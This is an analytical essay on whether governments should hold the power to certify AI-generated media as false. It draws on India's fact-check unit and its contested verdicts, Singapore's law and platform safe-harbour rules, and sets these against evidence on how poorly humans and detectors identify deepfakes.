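# Should states be the authority that certifies synthetic media as false?

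## What it means for a state to certify content as false

A state certifies content as false when a public authority examines something in circulation, such as a video of a minister or a claim about a new tax, and officially declares it untrue. Governments have long contradicted stories they dislike, but in recent years some have made laws under which a speaker must then publish a correction or a platform must take the item down. Singapore enacted such a law in 2019, and India's central government added a comparable power to its internet rules in 2023. Whether a state should hold this power is a question about knowledge as well as free speech, because officials have to find out that something is false before they can certify it, and the contested content is often about the government itself.

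Artificial intelligence has strengthened the case for letting states certify content as false. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or substantially altered. Deepfakes are synthetic media that realistically show real people, places or events as they never were. In *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, the Bombay High Court case about India's rule, the judge Gautam Patel (2024) described a politician's cloned voice and an actor's face on a stranger's body, then asked "who is to decide what is fake or false and what is authentic".

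Viewers cannot reliably tell by looking whether a video is AI-made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 short silent clips, half of them real and half AI-made, to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. The viewers judged 60% of the clips correctly, where guessing would have scored about 50%. They correctly identified only 43% of the clips generated entirely from a text prompt, and they mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI. The AI clips came from 2025 video generators, and better ones have appeared since. Fact-checkers are also seeing more AI-generated false content, which now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact examines, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

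### Denials, binding findings and labelling duties

Public argument tends to run together three things that a government can do about such content.

A state can issue an official denial, which declares some content false but places no legal duty on anyone. According to the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2024), the Press Information Bureau, the central government's press office, set up a fact-checking desk in November 2019 that publishes clarifications on its website. A newspaper can print a clarification, dispute it or ignore it.

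A state can make a binding finding that content is false, which obliges a speaker or platform to correct, label or remove it. Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA), the government can order a person to publish its correction.

A state can instead impose a labelling duty, which makes AI companies, publishers or platforms disclose that content is AI-generated, without the state ruling on whether it is true. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires professional users of AI who make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial.

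Labelling duties, official denials and binding findings require officials to know very different amounts. A labelling duty falls on the person who made the video, who already knows whether it is AI-generated, though a forger will not label a forgery. A denial or a binding finding requires officials to establish what happened, sometimes within hours.

A mistaken denial and a mistaken binding finding also harm different people. A government that issues a wrong denial loses some credibility, and the speaker can answer back, whereas a wrong binding finding removes a true statement or attaches an official falsehood to it until somebody gets the finding overturned.

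The same words, "This video is fake", can be a denial or a binding finding, depending on what happens to a person who disagrees. The comedian, editors and publishers who challenged India's 2023 rule emphasised this difference. They argued that the Press Information Bureau could already contradict any story, so the government did not need a new body to do that. They objected to the new fact-check unit because, in Patel's summary, it had "far more than a loud bark: it has fangs and claws".

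### Why "AI-generated" and "false" are different findings

Officials who establish that a file is AI-generated have not established that it is false, or the reverse. "AI-generated" describes how somebody produced the file, while "false" means that a claim doesn't match the facts, and the claim usually includes things outside the file, such as a caption, a date or a place name. The table covers the four possible combinations and assumes a perfectly accurate test for AI, which nobody has.

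| Case | Did AI make or alter it? | Is the claim false? | What a test for AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated speech | Yes | Yes | Flags it |
| A real speech that AI has dubbed into another language | Yes | No, if the translation is faithful | Flags it, though the speaker did say this |
| Old genuine footage with a wrong caption | No | Yes | Passes it, though it misleads viewers |
| A genuine recording, correctly described | No | No | Passes it |

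Lawmakers usually have fabricated speeches in mind. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore gives the example of a fabricated video in which Lee Hsien Loong, the country's former prime minister, made inflammatory remarks about China. It spread on an encrypted messaging service before anyone debunked it. The video was both AI-generated and false, but a test for AI can show only that no camera recorded the scene. Lee's office is far better placed than any software to determine whether he ever made similar remarks elsewhere.

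A dubbed speech can be AI-generated without being false. Suppose a minister speaks in Hindi and her office uses AI to produce a Tamil version in her own voice, with her lips matched to the new words. The test correctly flags it as AI-generated, but a viewer who takes that to mean "fake" will be wrong about what she said. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory and its network of fact-checking organisations, describes forgeries in which people used AI to alter match commentators' words and insert racist remarks. This is technically close to dubbing, since in both cases software puts new words in a real person's mouth. An honest translation differs from a slander only in whether the new words match the original, and somebody has to find the original to check.

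A certifier who relied on a test for AI would miss miscaptioned footage. Full Fact checked a false claim about attacks on Riyadh airport for which people had shared AI-generated footage and an old video of the airport in Dubai. The certifier would reject the generated footage but pass the Dubai video, although both supported the same claim.

EDMO's member organisations in the European Union and Norway published 1,361 fact-checking articles in June 2026, and 210 of them (15%) concerned content made or manipulated with AI. The share was 12% in October 2025, which EDMO (2025) called a record, but the number of AI articles was also 210 then, so the share rose because the total fell. Fact-checkers choose what to write about, so neither figure measures how much AI content is in circulation. Still, even a perfect test for AI would have had no bearing on about 85% of the June articles. Some of those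 covered false stories that needed no doctored picture, such as the claim that an arbitration court in The Hague had recognised Russian sovereignty over Crimea. Full Fact (2026) also finds that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication, and gives the example of election leaflets that put real figures in misleading bar charts.

Certifying a genuine, correctly described recording as false may be the most damaging mistake of all, even though the case looks easy. A politician filmed taking a bribe would want an authority to call the recording synthetic. Scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of dismissing a real recording as fake. The recording's appearance offers little protection against such a claim. In a test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers judged real footage of natural scenery correctly only about 48% of the time.

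Satire fits none of the four rows. If somebody uses AI to make a prime minister sing about his own tax bill, the event never happened, but the maker is not claiming that it did. A test for AI would flag the song, but an examiner could call it false only by treating the joke as a report, as some viewers always will. Patel quotes the definition of "fake" that India's Press Information Bureau uses for its own fact-checking, which covers factually incorrect content that can deceive its audience, whether or not anyone spread it intentionally. Neela Gokhale, the judge who sat with Patel and disagreed with him, held that the 2023 rule left satire and parody alone as long as they were not false or misleading, according to ThePrint's *‘Censorship’ or ‘no impact on criticism of govt’*. Almost all parody is literally untrue, so that condition protects satirists only when the certifier recognizes the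 work as a joke.

Some synthetic media also do harm without making any claim. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy notes that POFMA does not cover deepfakes that assert no fact. The school also describes bot-generated intimate images of students at the Singapore Sports School, and such images can harm their victims even when every viewer knows that AI produced them. Conversely, much false synthetic content does little damage. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assessed 112 false items, made or altered with AI, that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged 94 substantively misleading and 18 only narrowly inaccurate, and it found little or no potential for harm in 66 of the 112. The sample was not representative, so these proportions will not carry over to everything online. But a government that acted on every false AI-made item would spend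 much of its effort on items that do little harm.

### Safe harbour, and how advice becomes an order

Governments seldom need to deal with the person who posted something, because the law that governs platforms lets them put pressure on the platform instead.

Safe harbour is a platform's legal protection, usually conditional, from liability for what its users post. A service that carries millions of posts a day cannot choose and check each one beforehand the way a newspaper can. If it were liable for them as a publisher is, it would have to block most of them or close. Verfassungsblog (2024), an academic blog on constitutional law, treats the protection as a widely shared principle.

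Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act is a typical example. An intermediary, meaning a service that carries other people's content, keeps its immunity if, among other things, it exercises due diligence and follows the central government's guidelines. It loses the immunity if the government notifies it that material is being used for an unlawful act and it fails to remove that material quickly. The guidelines clause lets the executive add conditions by rule, without a new Act of Parliament, and how far it may go is regularly litigated.

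When a government office declares a post false, the declaration by itself is only a denial, and platforms may ignore it. It has more force if platforms must make reasonable efforts not to host whatever the office has identified as false in order to keep their safe harbour. India's 2023 rule set this condition for content about "any business of the Central Government". The office still cannot fine anyone or block anything, but a platform that makes no effort to keep the post off its service can lose its immunity and face lawsuits or prosecution over it. The platform loses almost nothing by deleting one user's post. Keeping it up risks a court case, in which the platform pays its lawyers even if it wins. So a platform that believes the post is true, and expects a judge to agree, still has a good reason to delete it.

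The Indian government rejected this account of its rule. Its Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, argued that the rule asked only for reasonable efforts and that nothing happened immediately to a platform that kept a post. The platform would lose its automatic immunity, he said, but if somebody sued, it could raise every defence and the court might restore the immunity. This is a fair description of the text. The challengers answered that no intermediary would ever take that risk, so the two sides disagreed much more about how platforms would behave than about the rule's wording.

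No platform joined the challenge to the 2023 rule; all the challengers were users, publishers or their associations. According to Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024), Patel took this as a sign that platforms would treat the unit's findings as final. But their absence also fits Mehta's claim that the platforms had asked the government to step in, so it is weak evidence on its own. X, formerly Twitter, did go to court over the government's takedown notices, a different use of section 79. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* reports that a judge dismissed its petition and that X appealed. Most platforms probably comply most of the time, since one post is worth so little to them, but X's case shows that a large company will sometimes fight when the demands become numerous enough. The Bombay High Court struck down the 2023 rule in September 2024. *'Important Issue'* (Bawa,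 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the ruling.

The speech that disappears in this way may be lawful. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people or platforms suppress lawful speech for fear of legal consequences. Platforms delete too much because they bear the legal risk while the loss falls on the user, and speakers decide not to post. Kunal Kamra, the stand-up comedian who gave the Indian case its name, jokes about politics and depends on social media to reach an audience, so he has to guess how an official would read a joke before he posts it. Cautious people hold back more when a rule is vague, which is why his side attacked the words "misleading" and "business of the Central Government" so hard.

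Chilling effects are difficult to prove because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write, so judges mostly have to infer the effect from the incentives a rule creates. Researchers can count deleted posts if platforms publish the figures, but secrecy makes even deletions hard to study. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes Indian officials using section 79 to get posts removed from Meta's services and X with little transparency and little recourse for the people who wrote them.

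### The working parts of a certification power

Five things determine how a state's power to certify content as false works: the evidence behind a finding, who makes it, its legal force, how it can be appealed and its effect on the audience. Schemes that look similar on paper can differ on all five.

Evidence may come from technical analysis of the file or from outside records and witnesses. A certifier of falsehood needs the outside evidence, for the reasons given in the table above. Choosing who decides usually involves a trade-off between knowledge and impartiality. Mehta argued that nobody knows the government's business better than the government, and he is obviously right on questions such as whether a ministry has issued a particular circular. The challengers replied that this makes the government a judge in its own cause. Both points are valid, and both are strongest for the same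 content, because the facts that only officials know are often the ones they have most reason to misreport.

A state's finding that content is false can be a denial that anyone may ignore, a threat to a platform's safe harbour, or an order backed by a penalty. The more legal force the finding has, the more it matters whether the speaker gets a hearing beforehand or only afterwards, who hears the appeal, and how long the content stays down in the meantime. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy points out that people can make and share a deepfake in minutes, while verification takes hours or days. If every finding had to wait for a hearing, it would often come too late to matter, but any mistake in a finding made without one stands while public attention moves on.

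A state's finding that content is false can be correct, lawful and open to appeal and still persuade nobody if people don't believe the certifier. When the polling company YouGov surveyed British adults for Full Fact in March 2026, government department websites were the only source in the survey that more people trusted than distrusted to give accurate information, though that trust varied with how people had voted.

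## The case for an official certifier, and governments' record so far

British readers trust government websites more than private fact-checkers, and defenders of official certification want to use that trust. They add that a government knows its own acts first hand, speaks quickly in an emergency, reaches the whole country and answers to voters and courts, and that private fact-checkers cannot keep up. These are good reasons for a government to publish denials, but weaker reasons to make its findings binding. India's central government has published enough denials since 2019 to suggest what would have happened if platforms had been required to act on every one.

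### What each argument supports

Suppose a forged letter announces that tax officers will read everyone's email. The finance ministry can check better than anyone else whether it sent the letter. In December 2025 India's Press Information Bureau answered a similar rumour by explaining that tax officials can see such data only during a formal search operation, according to NDTV's *Press Information Bureau Fact Check*. First-hand knowledge justifies a denial in such cases. It could also justify a binding finding on a question that a document settles, provided the ministry publishes the document. It doesn't justify a ruling on whether a hospital's ventilators are any good, because officials have no special access to the answer and may be defending their own purchase.

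One argument for an official certifier is speed. In a famous example from 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated image of an explosion beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter through accounts with paid verification ticks, one of them posing as a Bloomberg news feed. US share prices dipped for a few minutes. The fire department of Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon stands, posted that no explosion had happened, and prices recovered. The department needed no power over Twitter to correct the claim. It also had no stake in whether the image was real, and anyone near the building could have contradicted the department.

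India had a harder case on 10 November 2025, when a car exploded near Delhi's Red Fort and killed people. The explosion was real, so the fact-checkers had to identify a fake image of an event that had happened. NDTV reports that the bureau had debunked one such image by the following day.

A binding finding is also easiest to defend in an emergency. A denial does nothing about a forgery in a chat group whose members never see the denial, and *PIB Fact Check Unit*, the Press Information Bureau's official account of the service, warns that false information about the government can "even endanger life of the citizens". If a fabricated video is about to set off a riot, an order to hold it back for a day seems reasonable. But officials act that quickly by skipping the hearing. The argument therefore supports a short order against a specific file, which would lapse unless a court confirmed it,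 but gives no reason to keep the order after the panic is over.

Governments can also reach people whom a fact-checking website never will. A junior information minister, L. Murugan, told the Indian parliament in August 2026 that the state television and radio networks carry the bureau's fact checks, according to News On AIR's *Fact Check Unit in PIB mitigates fake news related to govt* (2026). This supports official denials, which a government can broadcast without legal power over anybody else. But the people who saw the forgery may not watch state television. An order that puts the correction on the original post, as Singapore's law allows, solves that problem, so reach also lends some support to binding findings. Such an order would also show a mistaken correction to everyone who read the true report.

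Defenders also point out that voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while a platform's users can only leave. The Indian government strongly holds this view. In August 2026, officials met Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, after a series of controversies that included its temporary restriction of a video posted by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. One official complained, "You cannot run your platform in India and follow the US Constitution" (Singh, 2026, *Centre directs Meta to curb deepfakes*).

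Courts can hold a government to account more easily for a binding finding than for a denial. An order has legal effects that a judge can review, while a newspaper that the government has merely called a liar has much less to sue over. Voters are a weaker check on an official certifier than they seem, because they judge a government partly on news about its conduct, which the certifier would be ruling on.

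The last argument is that private fact-checking is shrinking while the workload grows. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its programme of paying outside fact-checkers in the United States. The independent Indian site Alt News checked 39 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024. A shortage of checkers is a reason to spend public money on checking, but that money could go to independent organisations, and the shortage doesn't justify making a government's findings binding.

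An official unit would not fill the gap either. In 10 of Alt News's 39 cases, political parties, politicians or the media had spread the AI content as real. A unit that works for politicians in office is badly placed to handle such cases.

### The Press Information Bureau's output

The Press Information Bureau's fact-check service provides the largest body of evidence on official denials in India. Officers of the government's information service run it, and it reports to the head of the bureau, who is also the government's principal spokesperson. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, staff first compare a claim with official sources, such as government websites, press releases and gazettes, and then ask the ministry concerned. They do not use news reports or private research, or consult private fact-checkers. This works well for a forged circular, but neither step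 would catch a ministry's false account of its own conduct.

The Press Information Bureau published between 285 and 394 fact checks a year from 2020 to 2022, according to its *Yearly Fact Checks* (2026). It published 557 in 2023, 583 in 2024, 611 in 2025 and 433 in the first eight months of 2026. Including 19 from the last days of 2019, the total is 3,220.

The service received 279,118 queries between April 2020 and August 2026 and set aside 198,709 of them, or 71%, because they did not concern the central government. Most of what people wanted checked therefore lay outside the state's first-hand knowledge. The service published some 3,200 fact checks, against 80,409 relevant queries. That gap is not a measure of neglect, because one fact check can answer several queries and the bureau says it replies privately to every query within its remit.

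The service almost never confirms that a contested story is true, although "true" is one of its three official verdicts, beside "fake" and "misleading". The Wire, an independent Indian news site, published figures that the bureau had released under India's freedom-of-information law in April 2023. Of 1,223 fact checks, 1,189 (97%) had "busted" fake news. A reporter whose accurate story comes under attack therefore can't expect the service to vouch for it. The figure does not prove bias, though, because any fact-checker mostly publishes debunkings.

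The bureau then labelled The Wire's article on these figures "misleading". It had a fair point, because the article counted only published fact checks as queries the unit had acted on and ignored the private replies. But the bureau's own signed letter had left out the private replies, and its complaint included newer totals that it had not released when the article appeared.

### Denials that held up

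The service did some of its most useful work in May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan and the two countries fought for four days. NDTV's *Pib Fact-check* records that on 8 May the service denied that Pakistan had struck a military base in Amritsar, a claim people were spreading with a fake video. According to Bharat Express' *PIB Fact Check Denies Release Of Film ‘Aabeer Gulaal’ In India*, it also traced a video of a helicopter supposedly shot down over Kashmir to a 2019 crash, and warned of AI-made videos that showed invented Indian military losses.

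The helicopter finding is the most convincing of these because anyone could find the 2019 footage and compare it. With the AI-made videos, viewers had to rely more heavily on a government at war for the facts about its own losses. India had in fact lost aircraft, as its chief of defence staff acknowledged at the end of May, about three weeks after the ceasefire. Even where the "fake" label was correct, a viewer who took in only that word might easily have concluded that India had lost no aircraft.

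In addition to issuing denials, the government ordered the blocking of more than 1,400 web addresses during the operation, according to New Kerala's *PIB Fact Check Unit Debunks 2,913 Fake Claims, Blocks 1,400 URLs*. Outsiders can check the helicopter denial because the bureau named the video, but they can't check the blocking decisions from a total alone.

The service also has a natural advantage with deepfakes of ministers, because a minister's office can confirm what he did and did not say. During student protests in July 2026, it denied videos in which Modi and another minister, Piyush Goyal, appeared to threaten students, as NDTV reports. But others can expose these fakes too. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Attributes Statements to Indian Home Minister* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, cites Alt News's finding that a clip of the home minister, Amit Shah,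 had been manipulated so that he seemed to call for Modi's resignation.

### Accurate reports called fake

The service made its clearest error on 16 December 2020, when it stamped "fake" on a genuine recruitment notice from the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency. The notice was due to appear three days later in the government's jobs weekly. On 17 December the weekly's publisher, which belongs to the same ministry as the fact-checkers, announced that the Intelligence Bureau had confirmed the notice in writing. The service deleted its post, according to The Wire.

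Six months earlier the service had rejected media reports that a police task force in the state of Uttar Pradesh had told its officers to delete 52 Chinese apps from their phones. Alt News found that the advisory was real. Both mistakes weaken the argument from first-hand knowledge, because a government has thousands of offices and a fact-checker in Delhi may know no more than a newspaper about what one of them did last week.

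Other verdicts went against journalists who had criticised the government. *The embarrassment that is PIB Fact Check* (Tiwari, 2023) examines cases from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic and argues that the bureau treated denying a claim as if that disproved it. In one case, The Wire had reported on ties between leaders of the ruling party and the maker of ventilators that doctors in the state of Gujarat considered substandard. PIB Fact Check called the report "factually incorrect", saying the state had received the machines as a gift and had not bought them, although the article had said they were free.

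When the magazine Caravan reported that the government's scientific task force had not met in the week before Modi extended the lockdown, the service called the story baseless. The reporter asked for the meeting minutes, which would have settled the matter, but got no reply. Tiwari grants that the service helped against dubious WhatsApp messages.

In the best-documented case, the journalist Tapasya reported on 30 June 2022 that the government was making Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, compulsory for young children who receive free meals at state childcare centres. The women and child development ministry denied it on Twitter, and the bureau labelled the story fake without producing a document. Tapasya used the freedom-of-information law to ask for the evidence and published the replies in The Wire. The bureau's entire record was the ministry's tweet. The ministry cited guidelines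 under which Aadhaar was not mandatory, but it had issued them on 1 August, a month after the story. Tapasya is an interested party, but the dates and official replies do not depend on the reporter's opinion, and they show that the bureau relied on the ministry's own word to check a story about the ministry.

A more recent dispute, from January 2026, is less one-sided. Reuters reported that India was proposing to make smartphone manufacturers hand over their source code for security review. The bureau called the report "FAKE", but its statement confirmed that the government was consulting the industry on mobile security rules. The Wire describes documents that Reuters had from the meetings, and NDTV's *Pib Fact Check* reports that Reuters stood by its story.

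A news report carried by LexisNexis cites MAIT, an industry association, which said that officials had removed the source-code wording from the requirements in June 2025. If that is right, Reuters missed an amendment to a real document, and the government could have strongly rebutted its report by quoting the amendment. Instead, the bureau called the report "fake", a label that its own definition applies to unintentional errors as well as forgeries.

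Indian states have begun to copy the central model. Tamil Nadu created a fact-check unit in October 2023 and put Iyan Karthikeyan, the founder of a private fact-checking site, in charge. He brings professional experience, but the state government appoints him. In Karnataka, the Congress party had criticised the central government's rule that April, yet it announced its own unit within months of winning the state election, which suggests that parties worry less about official certification when they are in office. State units could cover some of the queries that the central bureau turns away. Like the bureau, they have first-hand knowledge of their own government's work and a reason to protect it.

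### Governments as makers of synthetic media

On 22 January 2026 US federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. About half an hour later the official White House account posted the same photograph, altered to show her sobbing. The White House did not disclose the change, according to the Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026).

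Outsiders could expose this forgery because the White House did not control Noem's post or a video by Levy Armstrong's husband. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that the video runs for more than seven minutes and that Levy Armstrong never appears to cry in it. In the video, an agent filming the arrest tells her, "We don't want to create a false narrative".

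Software was less help. According to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), Google's tool for detecting the company's hidden watermark first indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later test labelled it authentic. The White House never claimed the picture was real. When asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to a colleague's post that ended "The memes will continue".

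That answer is a defence worth considering, since much of the AI imagery that Fortune (2026) describes on official White House channels is cartoonish and unlikely to be mistaken for a record of events. The arrest photograph, however, was realistic, showed a defendant in a pending case, and came from the government prosecuting her. A defence lawyer told The Intercept that viewers might read her apparent distress as guilt.

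On 30 August 2026, President Donald Trump posted a video of Kharg Island, the site of Iran's main oil terminal, with a caption about it being "blown to smithereens". The American fact-checking site Lead Stories confirmed in *Fact Check* (2026) that Trump had posted the video and that it was AI-generated. The Irish Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026) reported that several hours later there was still no evidence of any attack. Walker's *Trump Shares AI Video, Appearing to Falsely Claim US Bombed Iran’s Kharg* (2026) adds that nobody could immediately tell whether Trump believed the video.

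Either the president knowingly spread a fabrication about his own armed forces, or the government's first-hand knowledge of its own acts had not reached him. Both possibilities are bad for official certification. An American unit on the Indian model, staffed by officials who report to the president's spokesperson, would also have had to declare the president's post false.

### Officials who call recordings fake

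In September 2025 a video circulated of objects falling from an upstairs window of the White House. The press team told several news outlets that a contractor had been doing maintenance. *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI* (Price, 2025) reports that hours later Trump said AI had made the video. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI", a remark The Durango Herald also carried. Trump made this claim about the video even though the footage was trivial, he had little to gain, and his own staff had already explained it.

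A vague accusation can have a similar effect without being false. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated imagery of the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he did not say which images he meant. Some of the circulating pictures may well have been synthetic. But nobody can check an accusation that doesn't identify specific images, and it casts doubt on genuine recordings too.

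Governments tend to add political accusations even to accurate denials. In September 2026 the White House dismissed images of Trump kissing an aide as fake, and Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *REVEALED*, confirmed with detection tools that AI had made them. The White House also blamed Democrats, although the reporters could find no clear origin for the images. The Indian bureau likewise attributed the July 2026 deepfakes of Modi to Pakistani propaganda networks. That may be true, but a minister's knowledge of what he said is no evidence of who forged the clip, and the attribution seems credible because the denial is.

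Officials can also have an interest in a doubtful recording being genuine. In 2020 the Indian Express reported that Delhi police thought somebody might have doctored a widely shared audio clip of Maulana Saad, a Muslim religious leader they were investigating. The police called the report incorrect, and the bureau repeated their denial as a fact check. According to Tiwari, the police then questioned the reporter, and the newspaper stood by its story. The police held the investigation's evidence about the clip, and a doctored clip would have damaged their case.

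### Conflict of interest

Nobody has audited a random sample of the bureau's 3,220 fact checks. Its critics, several of whom were its targets, chose the disputed cases, so those cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. Most of the output probably concerns forged letters, bogus schemes and fake websites, which the service is well placed to catch and has no motive to get wrong. Even a low overall error rate would offer little reassurance, because a certifier could be right about thousands of forged letters and still be unreliable on the few dozen stories that embarrass ministers.

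Mishi Choudhary, the founder of the digital rights group Software Freedom Law Centre India, draws the broadest conclusion, saying in SFLC.in's *Bombay HC sets aside IT amendment rules on govt’s fact-check unit* that governments should never be in the fact-checking business. That seems too strong, given the Pentagon image and the 2019 helicopter footage. In both cases outsiders could check the answer, and the fire department had nothing to gain from either answer. Certification becomes a problem when the certifier is a party to the dispute and also holds the only evidence.

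The bureau withdrew its verdict on the Intelligence Bureau notice within a day because another government office objected in writing. Journalists who objected had no comparable influence. The bureau's published rules explain how to report suspicious content but not how a publisher can contest a verdict, so Tapasya had to file information requests and then appeal for a fuller reply.

Party politics adds to the pressure. In November 2025 the opposition Congress party shared a video in which Modi tells the head of the election commission to go underground after allegations of vote theft. The bureau labelled it an AI-generated fake made to create distrust in elections, according to LatestLY's *Is Video Showing PM Narendra Modi Telling CEC Gyanesh Kumar That It's* (2025). The bureau was right that the video was synthetic, but its claim about the motive was the governing party's side of an argument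 about the conduct of an election, issued by civil servants as a fact check.

The gap between such verdicts and removal is narrowing. In July 2026, Business Standard reports, the central government told ministries to form quick response teams against fake content. Less than two weeks later, officials asked Meta to work with those teams to find and remove deepfakes faster. The Aadhaar story suggests the harm that could follow if ministries also use this channel against reporting. According to Tapasya, public reaction to the article led the ministry to quietly drop the requirement that August. If the ministry's denial had been enough to get the article removed in June, fewer parents would have read it, and the ministry would have had less reason to change the rule.

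## How a certifier can tell that a file is AI-generated

A ministry can expose a fake speech by asking the minister whether he gave it. If a disputed video shows a riot, an explosion or a stranger, there may be nobody to ask, so officials have to judge the file itself. They can look for traces the generator left by accident, a watermark the AI company added, or provenance data, which is a signed record of the file's origin and edits.

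Inspecting a file by eye helps less than most people expect. The viewers tested by Sarfraz and colleagues did well only on clips that AI had animated from a still picture, recognising 79% of them. In *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged 22 videos, 12 of them fake. They got 54.7% right, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake, and the specialists did no better than the students. Results vary a lot with the material. Average accuracy ranged from 28% to 78% across the studies reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026). Voices may be the hardest, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

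A certifier would most need to be good at spotting fakes by eye when judging crisis footage. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), researchers gave video generators the first frame of a real video and had them invent what happened next. All five reviewers labelled 633 of the resulting fakes as real. A certifier who searched the web for the opening image of such a video would find a genuine event, which could make the invented part more convincing.

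### Detectors

A detector is a program trained on large numbers of files labeled as real or AI-made. It gives a suspect file a score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports "AI-generated" if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Some detectors measure faint regularities in the pixels, and others look for unnatural changes between frames. Some recent ones use a general AI model that can also write out a reason for its verdict.

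Detectors do worse on files from generators that were not in their training data. The traces that generators leave change and become fainter as generators improve, according to the introduction to *AIGI-26* (2026), a test collection of 253,200 images covering 26 generators released since the start of 2025.

Compression does as much damage. Social media platforms re-encode uploaded videos, which wipes out much of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Liu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One detector, WaveRep, fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five re-encodings. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that ordinary JPEG compression could also significantly reduce performance on still images. Filming a screen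 with a phone destroys many of the traces that detectors look for and adds the phone's own noise.

A detector can also wrongly flag genuine footage as AI-generated. Shifting focus or grain from filming in low light can resemble the marks a generator leaves, and witnesses' videos of real events often have these flaws.

### Laboratory scores and scores on circulating content

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or through a free checking service in 2024. Seven analysts traced the originals where they could and labelled each item real or fake. The researchers then compared how open-source detectors performed on this collection and on the test data from the detectors' original publications. The table gives AUC for one detector of each type.

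| Detector | Type of file | Original test data | Content that circulated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 |

AASIST's score below 0.5 means it tended to rate genuine recordings as more suspicious than fake ones. The best commercial tools did much better in December 2024, judging 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the analysts used commercial detectors to help label recordings they could not trace.

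Retraining detectors on current material closes much of the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned one of the weak open-source image detectors and raised its accuracy on the same collection from 63% to 81%. After Chandra and colleagues' own retraining, audio detectors were still about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and about 18% less accurate on recordings with background music. India's central government would have to judge speech in dozens of languages, and anyone can add music to a forgery.

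In *Fit for Purpose?* (September 2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested commercial detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly American political content from social media. The best image tool, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of the images correctly, but a tool that called every image fake would have scored about 86%, because that share of the images was fake. The published rates imply that Reality Defender wrongly flagged about four of the 32 genuine images.

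Labelling every video fake would have scored 81.5%, higher than any of the three commercial tools. By the same arithmetic, one of those tools, AI or Not, wrongly flagged about 19 of the 32 genuine videos. These rates are rough because there were so few genuine files, but a certifier should worry most about flagging genuine files as fake.

General-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well in the same test. GPT-5 had the best video AUC of any system, 0.85, and scored 0.97 on images. Lin and colleagues suggest that web access may have helped the paid chatbots. Fact-checkers or news outlets had already verified every item in the test, so a chatbot with web access could sometimes have looked up the answer. It could not do that with a forgery made an hour ago.

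In a newer and harsher test, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues ran 18 research detectors on 10,000 videos and allowed each to flag 1% of the genuine ones by mistake. The best detector caught 14% of the fakes. They generated the fakes themselves, simulated the reposting and did not test commercial products, so a well-funded agency could probably do better. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) estimate that private detectors can be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the tool.

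### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because genuine posts far outnumber deepfakes. For example, if 1% of 1,000,000 posts are deepfakes, a detector that catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of other posts would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 deepfakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 other posts. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags would be right.

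A detector that caught 95% of deepfakes with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag only 990 posts, and about 91% of its flags would be right. In practice, using a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more fakes through. A detector that performed like the best one in Liu and colleagues' test would catch about 1,400 of the deepfakes and wrongly flag 9,900 other posts, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

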